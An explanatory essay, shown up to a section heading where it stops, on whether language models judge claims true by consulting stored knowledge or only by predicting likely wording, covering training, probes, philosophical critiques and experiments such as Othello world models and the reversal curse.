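# Can Language Models Judge Whether a Claim Is True by What They Know, or Do They Only Predict the Next Token?

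## What is the question, and how does a language model produce an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people routinely ask them whether something is true. The answers are often right, and researchers disagree about why. According to the evaluative-access view, the model gains general knowledge from training on a vast amount of text, and its verdict depends on comparing the claim with that knowledge. According to the next-token account, the verdict reflects only which words usually follow that kind of text.

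*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". This is false because Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago occur together in a lot of text. The short biography reproduced in *Question-to-Question Retrieval for Hallucination-Free Knowledge Access* (2025) mentions Honolulu once, as his birthplace, and Chicago twice, for his work there as a community organizer and his twelve years teaching constitutional law at the University of Chicago. A system that relied only on association would lean towards calling the sentence true.

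Suppose someone asks a model whether the sentence is true and the model answers "False". It could have reached that answer in different ways. It may have retrieved the person's birthplace and detected a mismatch with the city in the sentence. Or it may have learned that "False" usually follows quiz questions that pair a famous person with a plausible but wrong city.

### From a prompt to a verdict

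The program first splits the prompt (the text it receives) into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), gives the example of the string DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model processes those four tokens and does not receive the letters individually, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds the string contains.

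Each token then becomes a list of numbers, which changes as it passes through a series of steps called layers, several dozen in a typical model. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Through a mechanism called attention, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but never on later ones (Laubrock 2026, *Represented but misread*). The model computes its prediction from the state at the last position after the final layer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". For "Louisiana" to get a high probability, everything relevant about New Orleans has to reach the state at the word "in".

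The same rule means that the state at "Obama" cannot contain anything about the word "Chicago", which comes later in the sentence. If the model compares the claimed birthplace with a stored one, it must do so at "Chicago" or a later token, and researchers can record the states there.

The model uses the final state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

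The program running the model then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and lowering it makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. Suppose a model gives "False" a probability of 0.7 and "True" 0.3 after the Obama question. Greedy decoding prints "False" every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 prints "True" in about three runs out of ten, and at a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end.

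A single printed verdict therefore gives only coarse information about the model, and experimenters can often learn more by looking at the probabilities directly. Jurafsky and Martin show how to get a classification from them by writing a prompt that ends just before the answer and comparing the probabilities of the two candidate words. In the Obama example, these are P("True" | prompt) and P("False" | prompt), where the bar means "given".

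The answer "False" is a predicted token whether or not the model checked the claim against what it knows. Kalai and colleagues remark that, from a purely statistical standpoint, calling a language model autocomplete is no more significant than observing that human speakers produce one word at a time. When a witness in court says "no", we can't tell from the word alone whether the witness remembered or guessed. Similarly, a correct "False" doesn't prove that the model checked the claim. To find out, we have to examine how its verdicts vary across many claims and wordings, or the computation that precedes them.

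### What training rewards

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that govern its layers, and training sets these. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program runs through an enormous collection of text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a passage of T tokens it is

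L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the T positions and p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that really stood at position t, given everything before it. Suppose the text so far is "Obama was" and it continues "born in Honolulu". Treating each word as one token, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Word that came next | Probability the model gave it | −log |
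| --- | --- | --- |
| born | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Honolulu | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.84. Most of it comes from "Honolulu". If the model had given "Honolulu" a probability of 0.6, the loss would have been 0.48. The program now adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

The formula has no term for truth. Training on a page that gives Kenya as the birthplace pushes the weights towards "Kenya" by the same arithmetic, whether or not the page is correct. If pretraining favours true continuations, it does so because of what the text contains and what helps in predicting it. The formula also doesn't determine how a model reduces its loss, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it a philosophical mistake to infer from a system's training objective how the system achieves it.

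### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is an instruction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model, Ministral 3 3B. When given an instruction, the base version continues the text, while the version trained to follow instructions responds to it.

This complicates any test of what a base model knows. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks contain deliberately wrong answers, followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model that sees a question and the word "Answer:" may produce a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, which would be a good continuation of a textbook. So if a base model continues the Obama question with "True", we cannot tell from this alone whether it lacks the fact or is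 imitating a text in which somebody gets it wrong. Chan and colleagues conclude that correct reasoning in a base model is incidental to what it was optimized for. This is a good reason not to take its answers at face value, but it does not settle what the model learned during training.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to instructions paired with good responses, but counts only the errors on the response. Preference tuning uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. For mathematics or code, the reward can be based on checking whether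 the answer is correct.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly released family of models in which one base model is trained into both an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which writes out a long reasoning trace first. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the first stage of pretraining for Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens and post-training used 45 billion, less than one per cent as much. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that post-training for the 7-billion-parameter Think model included roughly 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. These numbers make it plausible that a model gets nearly all its facts from pretraining and that post-training mostly changes how it responds.

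A post-trained model still produces one token at a time from a probability distribution, but post-training has changed which continuations are probable. According to Chan and colleagues, developers intend correctness and helpfulness to become part of what makes a continuation likely. In a Think model, the verdict also depends on the reasoning trace, because the model conditions on that text when it produces "True" or "False". For example, it may have written "Obama was born in Honolulu" two lines earlier.

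### What counts as the model's own knowledge

Parametric knowledge is the information a model can draw on from its trained weights alone. Despite the name, it can include errors that were common in the training text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this knowledge does not update once training ends, so a model cannot rely on its weights for the result of last week's election.

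Commercial assistants get around this by searching the web or reading documents that the user supplies. Those aids make the present question harder to test. If the prompt already contains a page that gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu, a model can reach "False" by comparing the claim with the page, which tests reading. The dispute is about what happens when the prompt has no such page and the information could come only from the model's weights.

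The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that a speaker who wants to reach an understanding implicitly asks the listener to accept the utterance as justified, and he called this a validity claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that "validity" here differs from its sense in formal logic, where a valid argument preserves truth. Habermas distinguished claims to truth about the world, rightness under shared norms, and sincerity about the speaker's own mind. When a tour guide tells a group that Obama was born in Chicago, a listener can object that it is false, that the guide has no business making things up for paying visitors, or that the guide does not believe it. If the listener objects, the two can move to what Habermas called discourse, where the speaker has to give reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports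 the objection that the list of three claims is incomplete, because a listener might also reject an utterance for its volume or style. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, complains that Habermas never defined the term precisely and said only that rightness and sincerity are analogous to truth. Most experiments on language models concern truth, where a researcher can mark the answers against a key. Whether a model can take part in discourse at all is a separate dispute.

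### The measuring tools

The simplest measurement is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the words it produced. In the worked example, the three words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Their product is 0.08 and its logarithm is −2.53, which is also the sum of the three separate logarithms. Values nearer zero mean the model gave the words a higher probability. But the value depends on how an answer is worded as well as what it means. "The capital of Hawaii" names the same place as "Honolulu" and would probably get a much lower value, because fewer people phrase it that way.

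Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To test a model's calibration, we can collect the claims it rated 70% likely to be true and count how many are true.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. AUROC measures the ability to tell cases apart. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as does forecasting 30% every day, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false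 ones at 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Researchers look inside the model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its hidden states. They run many true and false statements through the model, record the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and train the probe to predict from that state alone whether the statement is true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are considering. If the hidden states for true and false statements separate along a line, that line is called a truth direction.

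Probes can recover the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without negation. In every model, probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Post-training doesn't improve answers on every task, though. When the question was whether a human or an AI had written a German text, the same kind of training made answers less accurate on average.

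Even when a probe succeeds, its classifier may pick up information the model never uses. Causal interventions address this by changing a hidden state and observing whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and even at pictures of it. When they amplified the pattern, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, and named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. A similar test for truth would take the hidden state at the end of "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", push it along the supposed truth direction, and check whether the model's answer changes from "False" to "True".

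## What do the two sides claim, and where do they disagree?

The argument that language models can judge whether a claim is true by what they know starts from what it takes to predict text well. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a transcript in which a physics student interviews an old professor, who thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer, a model has to anticipate how the professor will understand the question, what physics the professor knows and how the professor will apply it. If a model could do this for an answer nobody had given before, it could reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

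A lot depends on that "if", because a model can cut its average error considerably by learning grammar, stock phrases and passages that websites copy from one another. The example shows that knowing physics would help with prediction, but not how much physics any particular model has learned.

The other main argument is that a training objective doesn't determine the mechanism that training produces, which is also the point of Herrmann and Levinstein's warning. Scott Alexander develops this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet someone doing a maths problem is usually thinking about neither. Predictive learning sits between evolution and thought. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when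 it is wrong. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child does end up adding. The essay compares AI companies to evolution and next-token training to the brain's predictive learning.

Alexander also cites research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude internally represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space, and compares this with the expected line length using an operation similar to a rotation. A line break is a token, so Claude is predicting the next token here, and it does so by something closer to measuring the line than to recalling which letters tend to come before a break.

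These examples show that training a model to predict words doesn't imply that it only tallies words internally. They don't show what a model does when someone asks about Obama's birthplace, because selection can also produce crude shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention toads, whose visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects because toads with that response caught more flies. A toad can eat well without distinguishing flies from other such objects. Training might similarly leave a model with a rough cue for truth that works on most of the text it has seen.

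In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper concludes that prediction is a capacity a language model has and can use in different ways. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early base model. Like any base model, GPT-2 just continued the text, in this case with a description of "the first president ever to resign under fire", who never existed. Today's assistants answer the question because of their post-training. They will even write grammatical but very surprising text on request, which seems odd for a system that can only produce the likeliest continuation.

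One reader replied under the article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, the hidden part of the prompt shifts them further, and nearly all the information comes from the base model. The same reasoning would cover the surprising text, because surprising text is the probable continuation of a request for it. Piper and the reader are describing different things, though, and both descriptions can be true.

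### Three claims in "just a next-token predictor"

People use this phrase for at least three claims:

- **Training:** developers train the model to predict the next token.
- **Output:** whatever the model computes, it delivers the result as probabilities for the next token.
- **Wording:** the model's verdict on a claim depends only on which words usually follow text worded like that.

The training claim is true of base models but incomplete for assistants and reasoning models. The output claim is true of all three by construction. Only the wording claim rules out evaluative access, because the other two allow the probability of "False" to depend on comparing Chicago with a stored birthplace.

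Suppose a student practises on old multiple-choice exams until they can predict the official answer key. In the real exam, their answers are predictions of the key. They may make these predictions by working out every problem, or by picking the longest option because they have noticed it is usually right. The training and the answers are the same in both cases, so we would have to change the questions to find out which method the student used.

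Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept the training claim but argue that calling models "just" next-token predictors understates what they are. One of their reasons is that users see models as joke tellers and sources of advice. This is weak evidence against the wording claim, since a system could produce passable jokes and advice from typical wording alone.

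The next-token account disagrees with evaluative access only if it includes the claim that the model relies on surface features of wording, such as phrasing, style and which names occur together. In quizzes and fact-checks, "False" usually follows false statements, so a perfect predictor of the verdict would have to sort true statements from false ones. Saying that the model gives the usual continuation would then describe the same behaviour as saying that it judges whether the claim is true.

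The two sides disagree about whether a model's verdict on a claim depends only on the claim's wording or also on the information the model has stored about its subject. Suppose a model has Honolulu stored as Obama's birthplace and answers "False" to the claim that he was born in Chicago. If we changed the stored birthplace to Chicago and kept the wording of the claim the same, the verdict would stay "False" according to the next-token account and change to "True" according to the evaluative-access view. This is hard to test cleanly because the same weights hold both the model's habits of wording and its information about Obama.

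### Form without meaning

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they argued that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings. They said that training text supplies only the forms, so a model that learns from it has no access to meaning.

Their octopus test, which Goldstein and Levinstein retell, illustrates this. Two people on separate islands talk through a telegraph cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how the two use the word "tree" and can imitate either of them quite well. Then one of the people invents a catapult and tells the other about it. The octopus has no experience of the islands, so according to the argument it can't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works.

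Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world produces such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that text about cats exists because of cats, which gives even a text-only model an indirect causal connection to them. Many newer models also take images as input, so the design doesn't inherently rule out sensory input. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the octopus represents the catapult.

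The octopus may not need to understand trees and catapults as the islanders do to judge claims. Suppose the islanders have written for months that the only well is on the south beach, and then one of them writes that it is on the north beach. An octopus that had kept track of the earlier messages could notice the conflict without ever having seen a well. Evaluative access requires only the ability to notice such conflicts.

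Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the argument to the large models of the time. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) because it strings together words and phrases from its training data according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. They argued that readers are so used to human speakers, who mean something and have a listener in mind, that they imagine an author behind any fluent text and read coherence into it. High scores on tests of language understanding didn't persuade them that models understand, because a model can exploit accidental cues in the test questions.

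"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a decent reason to deny communicative intent, but a much weaker reason to deny a model of the world, which is the part that matters for the claim that language models track only wording.

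Goldstein and Levinstein raise four objections to the parrot argument. Human thinking also involves much pattern recognition, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. Representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words, for example in a physics textbook. Models have abilities that nobody specifically trained them for, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers who look inside models report structured representations that are hard to reconcile with mere parroting. The first two objections show only that the parrot argument is inconclusive. Whether it is wrong depends on what models can do and what researchers find inside them.

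### What a model "knows"

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, makes a different argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), using three prompts. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably produce "Neil Armstrong". After "Twinkle twinkle" it will produce "little star", and after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned once the ring was destroyed, "the Shire". To us, these answers relate to truth in different ways. Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world and Frodo's return is a fact about a story, while "little star" is just how the rhyme goes. Shanahan argues that the model does the same thing each time, generating words that are statistically likely to come next.

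Shanahan therefore thinks it is a category mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but those words don't make a claim that anyone could know to be true. A model may have complicated internal mechanisms for predicting words, but in his view these "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. The model cannot check its words against the world or against what other speakers accept. Shanahan does allow that it stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

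"Sensitive to the truth" can mean two things here. It can mean being able to check a claim against the world, which a model working from its weights alone cannot do. It can also mean responding differently to true and false claims because of stored information about their subject, and the model's lack of access to the world does not rule that out in advance. An encyclopedia stores information but leaves the comparison to its reader. Someone who doubts a sentence about Burundi has to look up the entry and notice the mismatch themselves. The two views disagree about whether a language model can also make that comparison itself.

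Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects many readers' interpretation of his 2022 paper, that chatbots can't have beliefs because they are just next-token predictors. He now says he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it applies most naturally to a creature that finds things out and then acts differently. A person asked whether a pot is full can walk over and look, which a simple chatbot can't do. The word fits better as a system gains vision, tools such as web search, and eventually a robot body.

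Shanahan's position seems compatible with a model that compares claims with what it has stored, though he would hesitate to call the result a belief. The additions to the model that would make him less hesitant are also the ones experimenters have to remove to test the knowledge stored in its parameters.

### A perfect predictor can still say false things

Another argument for the next-token side applies even if models learn a great deal about the world. Suppose a pure predictor had somehow worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and someone gave it the text "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". In existing text, those words usually lead to something like "not yet known", or to an advertisement for supplements. A good predictor would continue in the same way and not state the cure. If the prompt were instead written to look like a medical textbook from 2050, the predictor should continue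 it as science fiction, because that is what a text with such an opening is most likely to be today.

A good predictor also reproduces mistakes where they are likely to appear, as with the wrong answers in textbooks. At first, a model becomes more truthful as its predictions improve, because a lot of text is accurate. Later improvements may not make it more truthful, because they come from imitating people's errors more exactly. Instruction tuning doesn't fully remove the problem, because it makes the model predict what a helpful answerer would say, and that answerer doesn't know everything.

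This argument is a reason to distrust a predictor's statements, but it doesn't support the wording claim, because the imagined model has the cure stored and doesn't output it. If such models exist, their answers will leave out information they have stored, and researchers will have to find it some other way. The argument also applies best to base models, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that no existing text contains, if developers can reliably check it.

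### Assertion and testimony

Some critics object to treating a model's output as an assertion. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that people who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, imply that they believe it for good reasons, and accept follow-up questions and cross-examination. Listeners can also remember how often they have been right and trace a rumour back to the person who started it. According to TsviBT, model text has nobody behind it who can be held to account in these ways, so people should not share it as if someone had written it.

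TsviBT concedes that the objection would hold even if language models turned out to be minds, because someone who posts a model's text still isn't giving their own testimony. So the objection doesn't depend on how the model reached its verdict. Even if a model had compared Chicago with Honolulu well, a person who pasted its answer into a discussion would be vouching for something they hadn't checked.

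Monti (2026) reaches a related conclusion from Habermas's theory of validity claims in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. Monti connects each kind of claim with a relation speakers have to the world: truth claims rest on contact with the objective world, rightness claims on relationships with other people, and sincerity claims on the speaker's own inner life. On this account, a chatbot has none of these relations, and its statements are related to the truth claims in its training text only by probability. Monti says that chatbots produce a communicative performance without full communicative competence, the know-how needed to reach an understanding with others who share the same world.

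Monti also denies that chatbots can question and revise the norms they operate under. If the developers ban a word, a human speaker in the same position could dispute the ban and argue for a better rule, while the chatbot just doesn't use the word. A chatbot can change its answer when a user challenges it, but it has no experience of its own to settle the matter. When a user asks for its reasons, it may only produce text that resembles an explanation. Monti thinks it would help if chatbots could show which training sources influenced a statement, but they still wouldn't be equal partners in a discussion.

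If Monti is right, a chatbot can't fully raise or defend a validity claim. Monti's argument leaves open the narrower question of whether a chatbot can assess the truth of such a claim. A clerk can find errors in the names on a form by checking them against a register, without having met anyone listed. A model with evaluative access would have something like the clerk's ability.

### Answering without weighing the evidence

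Part of the disagreement is about what "evaluate" means. A model asked for an immediate answer on whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true will say yes. It hasn't gone through the proof in the time it takes to produce one token, but most people who can state the theorem haven't gone through the proof either.

A middle position holds that when a model answers without writing out any reasoning, it usually hasn't weighed the evidence for itself. It gives the answer that appears in relevant human texts, and it relies most on texts that resemble the sources of truthful answers in post-training. The answer is still more than parroting because it combines many texts. The average of many human forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, and combining texts might help a model in a similar way. If the model reasons in writing first, that reasoning is more likely to determine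 its verdict, although written reasoning sometimes has little effect on the conclusion.

We can roughly picture the answer as a weighted count of the training documents, where those most similar to the question count more. For Obama's birthplace, a great many biographies would count toward Honolulu and some conspiracy websites toward Kenya. Pages about his career in Chicago mostly wouldn't count toward any answer, since they don't say where he was born.

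Repeating what documents state can't explain every correct answer a model gives. For example, hardly any document says whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell, so a model that answers correctly right away probably has to retrieve both birth dates and compare them. The model might also do some evaluation during training, if storing many related facts compactly leads it to a conclusion that no document states.

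Evaluative access requires a model to compare a claim with stored information, but not to examine the evidence for that information. Someone who rejects "Obama was born in Chicago" because they remember that he was born in Honolulu is using what they know, even if they have never seen the birth certificate. This leaves room for the middle position, since a model could have evaluative access and still depend entirely on what people have written. The two views disagree about whether a model retrieves the birthplace and compares it with the claim, or only reacts to how the sentence sounds.

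### Encoding, using and knowing what one knows

Supporters of evaluative access also make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a model encodes truth, meaning that a probe can detect a difference between its hidden states for true and false claims. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the corresponding idea in philosophy, that a state carries information about something if the two are connected by probability, as smoke is with fire. A hidden state might carry information about truth in this sense without influencing the model's answer.

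A stronger claim is that the model has evaluative access, meaning that it uses this information when it judges. This matches another condition that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, that an internal representation must help cause the system's behaviour. In the Obama example, the mismatch between Chicago and Honolulu would have to help make "False" probable. Testing this requires causal interventions or carefully chosen comparisons of verdicts.

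The strongest claim is that the model knows what it does and doesn't know. It could then tell that it can judge where Obama was born but not where some village mayor was born in 1911. A model without this ability could still use its knowledge well, judging claims about famous people correctly but bluffing about the mayor. TsviBT complains about something similar, saying that people will generally admit they don't know much about seventeenth-century Spain, while models are much less likely to. This is a reason to doubt that models know their limits, but it doesn't show that they ignore what they do know.

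### Where the predictions differ

Under both views, models should be right about many ordinary claims, so their accuracy on those claims can't show which view is correct. Better tests use claims that a model would get wrong if it relied only on typical wording.

One way to test the two views is to compare a model's verdicts on claims with the log-probabilities it assigns to them. Some correlation is likely on either view, because people write true things about Obama's birthplace, for example, more often than false ones. The informative cases are false claims in natural wording and true claims in wording few people would use, such as "The forty-fourth American president came into the world in the capital of the fiftieth state."

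The Chicago sentence is a familiar falsehood, meaning that its words often occur together but hardly anyone asserts it. A model might reject it merely out of the quiz habit, so the test has to include true sentences of the same form. Popular errors are falsehoods that people do assert, such as the idea that we use only ten per cent of our brains. Very famous errors like this one make poor tests, because the sentence so often precedes "is a myth" that a model could reject it from wording alone. Less famous errors work better, provided the training text also contains the correction. Without the correction, a model could consult its knowledge and still accept the error, because that is what it learned.

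Rewording a claim tests whether a model's verdict depends on what the claim says or on how it is worded. People also change their answers when a question is reworded, so it matters how much the model's verdicts change, and an inconsistent model may still have the information. Another test compares the model with an outside observer. Researchers train a second model to predict, from the questions alone, which ones the first model will get wrong, then check whether using the first model's hidden states improves the prediction. If it doesn't, that counts against the idea that the first model has information about its own errors that an observer lacks, but the model may still use what it knows when it judges a claim.

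| Test | If verdicts follow typical wording | If the model consults its knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts against log-probabilities | Verdicts follow the log-probability of the sentence, so clumsy truths tend to get "False" | Verdicts can go against the log-probability, so clumsy truths still get "True" |
| Familiar falsehoods | The model tends to accept false sentences whose words often occur together | The model rejects them if it has stored the relevant fact |
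| Rewording | Verdicts change with phrasing, even when the meaning stays the same | Paraphrases get the same verdict and negations get the opposite one |
| Outside observers | An observer who sees only the questions predicts the model's errors as well as its hidden states do | The hidden states predict errors better, if the model also knows the state of its own knowledge |
| Popular errors | The model sides with whatever people repeat most often | The model can side with a correction that is rarer in its training text |

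## Why would predicting text teach a model what is true?

To judge a claim by what it knows, a model must have stored facts in a usable form and learned to compare claims with them. Pretraining doesn't directly reward either. Storing Obama's birthplace clearly helps a model predict text, but it is less clear how detecting that a sentence it has just read is false would help.

### Learning more than phrases

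The clearest evidence that prediction can teach a model more than stored phrases comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The lists contained only the names of squares in the order of play, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still read from the model's hidden states which discs were on which squares. When the researchers edited a hidden state to match a board with one disc flipped, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. Keeping track of the board helps predict the next legal move, and the model had learned to do it from the moves alone.

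Beckmann and Queloz describe a related effect called grokking. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, its performance on new examples sometimes jumps to nearly perfect, while measures of its internal complexity fall. The network seems to have replaced the memorized cases with a rule.

Ordinary text is a harder test because it contains exceptions and contradictions. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) asked what a model does when a general statement in its training text conflicts with the pattern of the examples. They give the example of a model that writes weather reports for London in 2050. It could copy the temperatures from 2023 reports, or it could make them warmer because scientific papers in its training text predict warming.

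Meinke and Evans trained Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to advise on injured body parts. The training data also included general statements that the assistant does answer questions about certain other body parts, which never came up in the conversations. A model that only continued the pattern would refuse those questions too. On average, statements of this kind shifted the log-odds between "Sure" and "Sorry" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by 0.58 in the direction they described. That would raise a 1% chance of "Sure" to about 1.8%, though Meinke and Evans give the figure as 3%.

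The effect is tiny but consistent. It also appeared in models trained on profiles of teachers from different countries and statements about how many of the teachers there are women. Further checks ruled out simple keyword matching. So a general statement can change what a model predicts in a different kind of text, which a store of phrases wouldn't explain. The effect grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest was GPT-3, from 2020, so these results don't show how strong the effect is in 2026 models.

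### Where this learning falls short

A model trained on text stating that Alice's husband is Bob may fail when asked who Bob's wife is. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* to illustrate the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. The curse concerns reversals that follow from the original statement. It is usually summarized as a model trained on "A is B" failing at "B is A", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against taking this literally, because swapping the two names doesn't always give a sentence that follows from the original.

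Newer models still have this problem if they learn the facts in the ordinary way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey through Time". For many other facts, the training data included both directions, so the model could have learned that the relation is reversible. It still got close to 0% of the reversed questions right.

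Changing the training helps. One variant trains the model on a sentence with a part blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, so the model practices filling in the director from the film. This raised accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities and to 17% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the researchers never blanked out the name itself. Ma and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing its training data.

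Even the models that succeed seem to store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the hidden states for the two were far apart, and in Gemma a linear classifier couldn't distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the reversal curse to the order of words in training. Models that saw both orders did about equally well in both directions, so misunderstanding inverse relations wasn't the cause.

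The reversal curse may matter less for judging claims than for answering questions. The claim that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey through Time" contains both the director and the title, so a model could start from whichever one leads to the stored fact. But a model clearly can't look up a fact in its weights the way we can search a database by any column.

Models also have trouble with events that are unlikely but possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word. The models usually gave a higher probability to a doctor discovering the cure for a disease than to a stamp discovering it. But every model performed at chance or below when the possible word had little to do with the topic and the impossible word was closely related to it, as when the choice was between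 a guest and a medication discovering the cure.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. The first generation of Gemma models beat the second. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performance on these pairs never rose above chance during training. The newest models in the comparison date from around 2024 and all are base models, so it is unclear how 2026 assistants would do.

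The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording, which complicates this kind of test. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency strongly affected their own results. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, address this by keeping the sentence the same and changing what comes before it. For example, if the piano is in front of Ali, it will be on Ali's right after Ali turns left, but not after Ali turns right. All 20 models tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people overall, and they did worst on spatial relations like this one. Spatial relations may be hard to learn from text because people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as that bananas are yellow.

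This is a reason not to use a sentence's probability to measure whether the model treats the sentence as true. It tells us less about how the model answers when asked whether a claim is true, since a model could give "medication" a high probability and still answer "False".

### Reliable and unreliable authors

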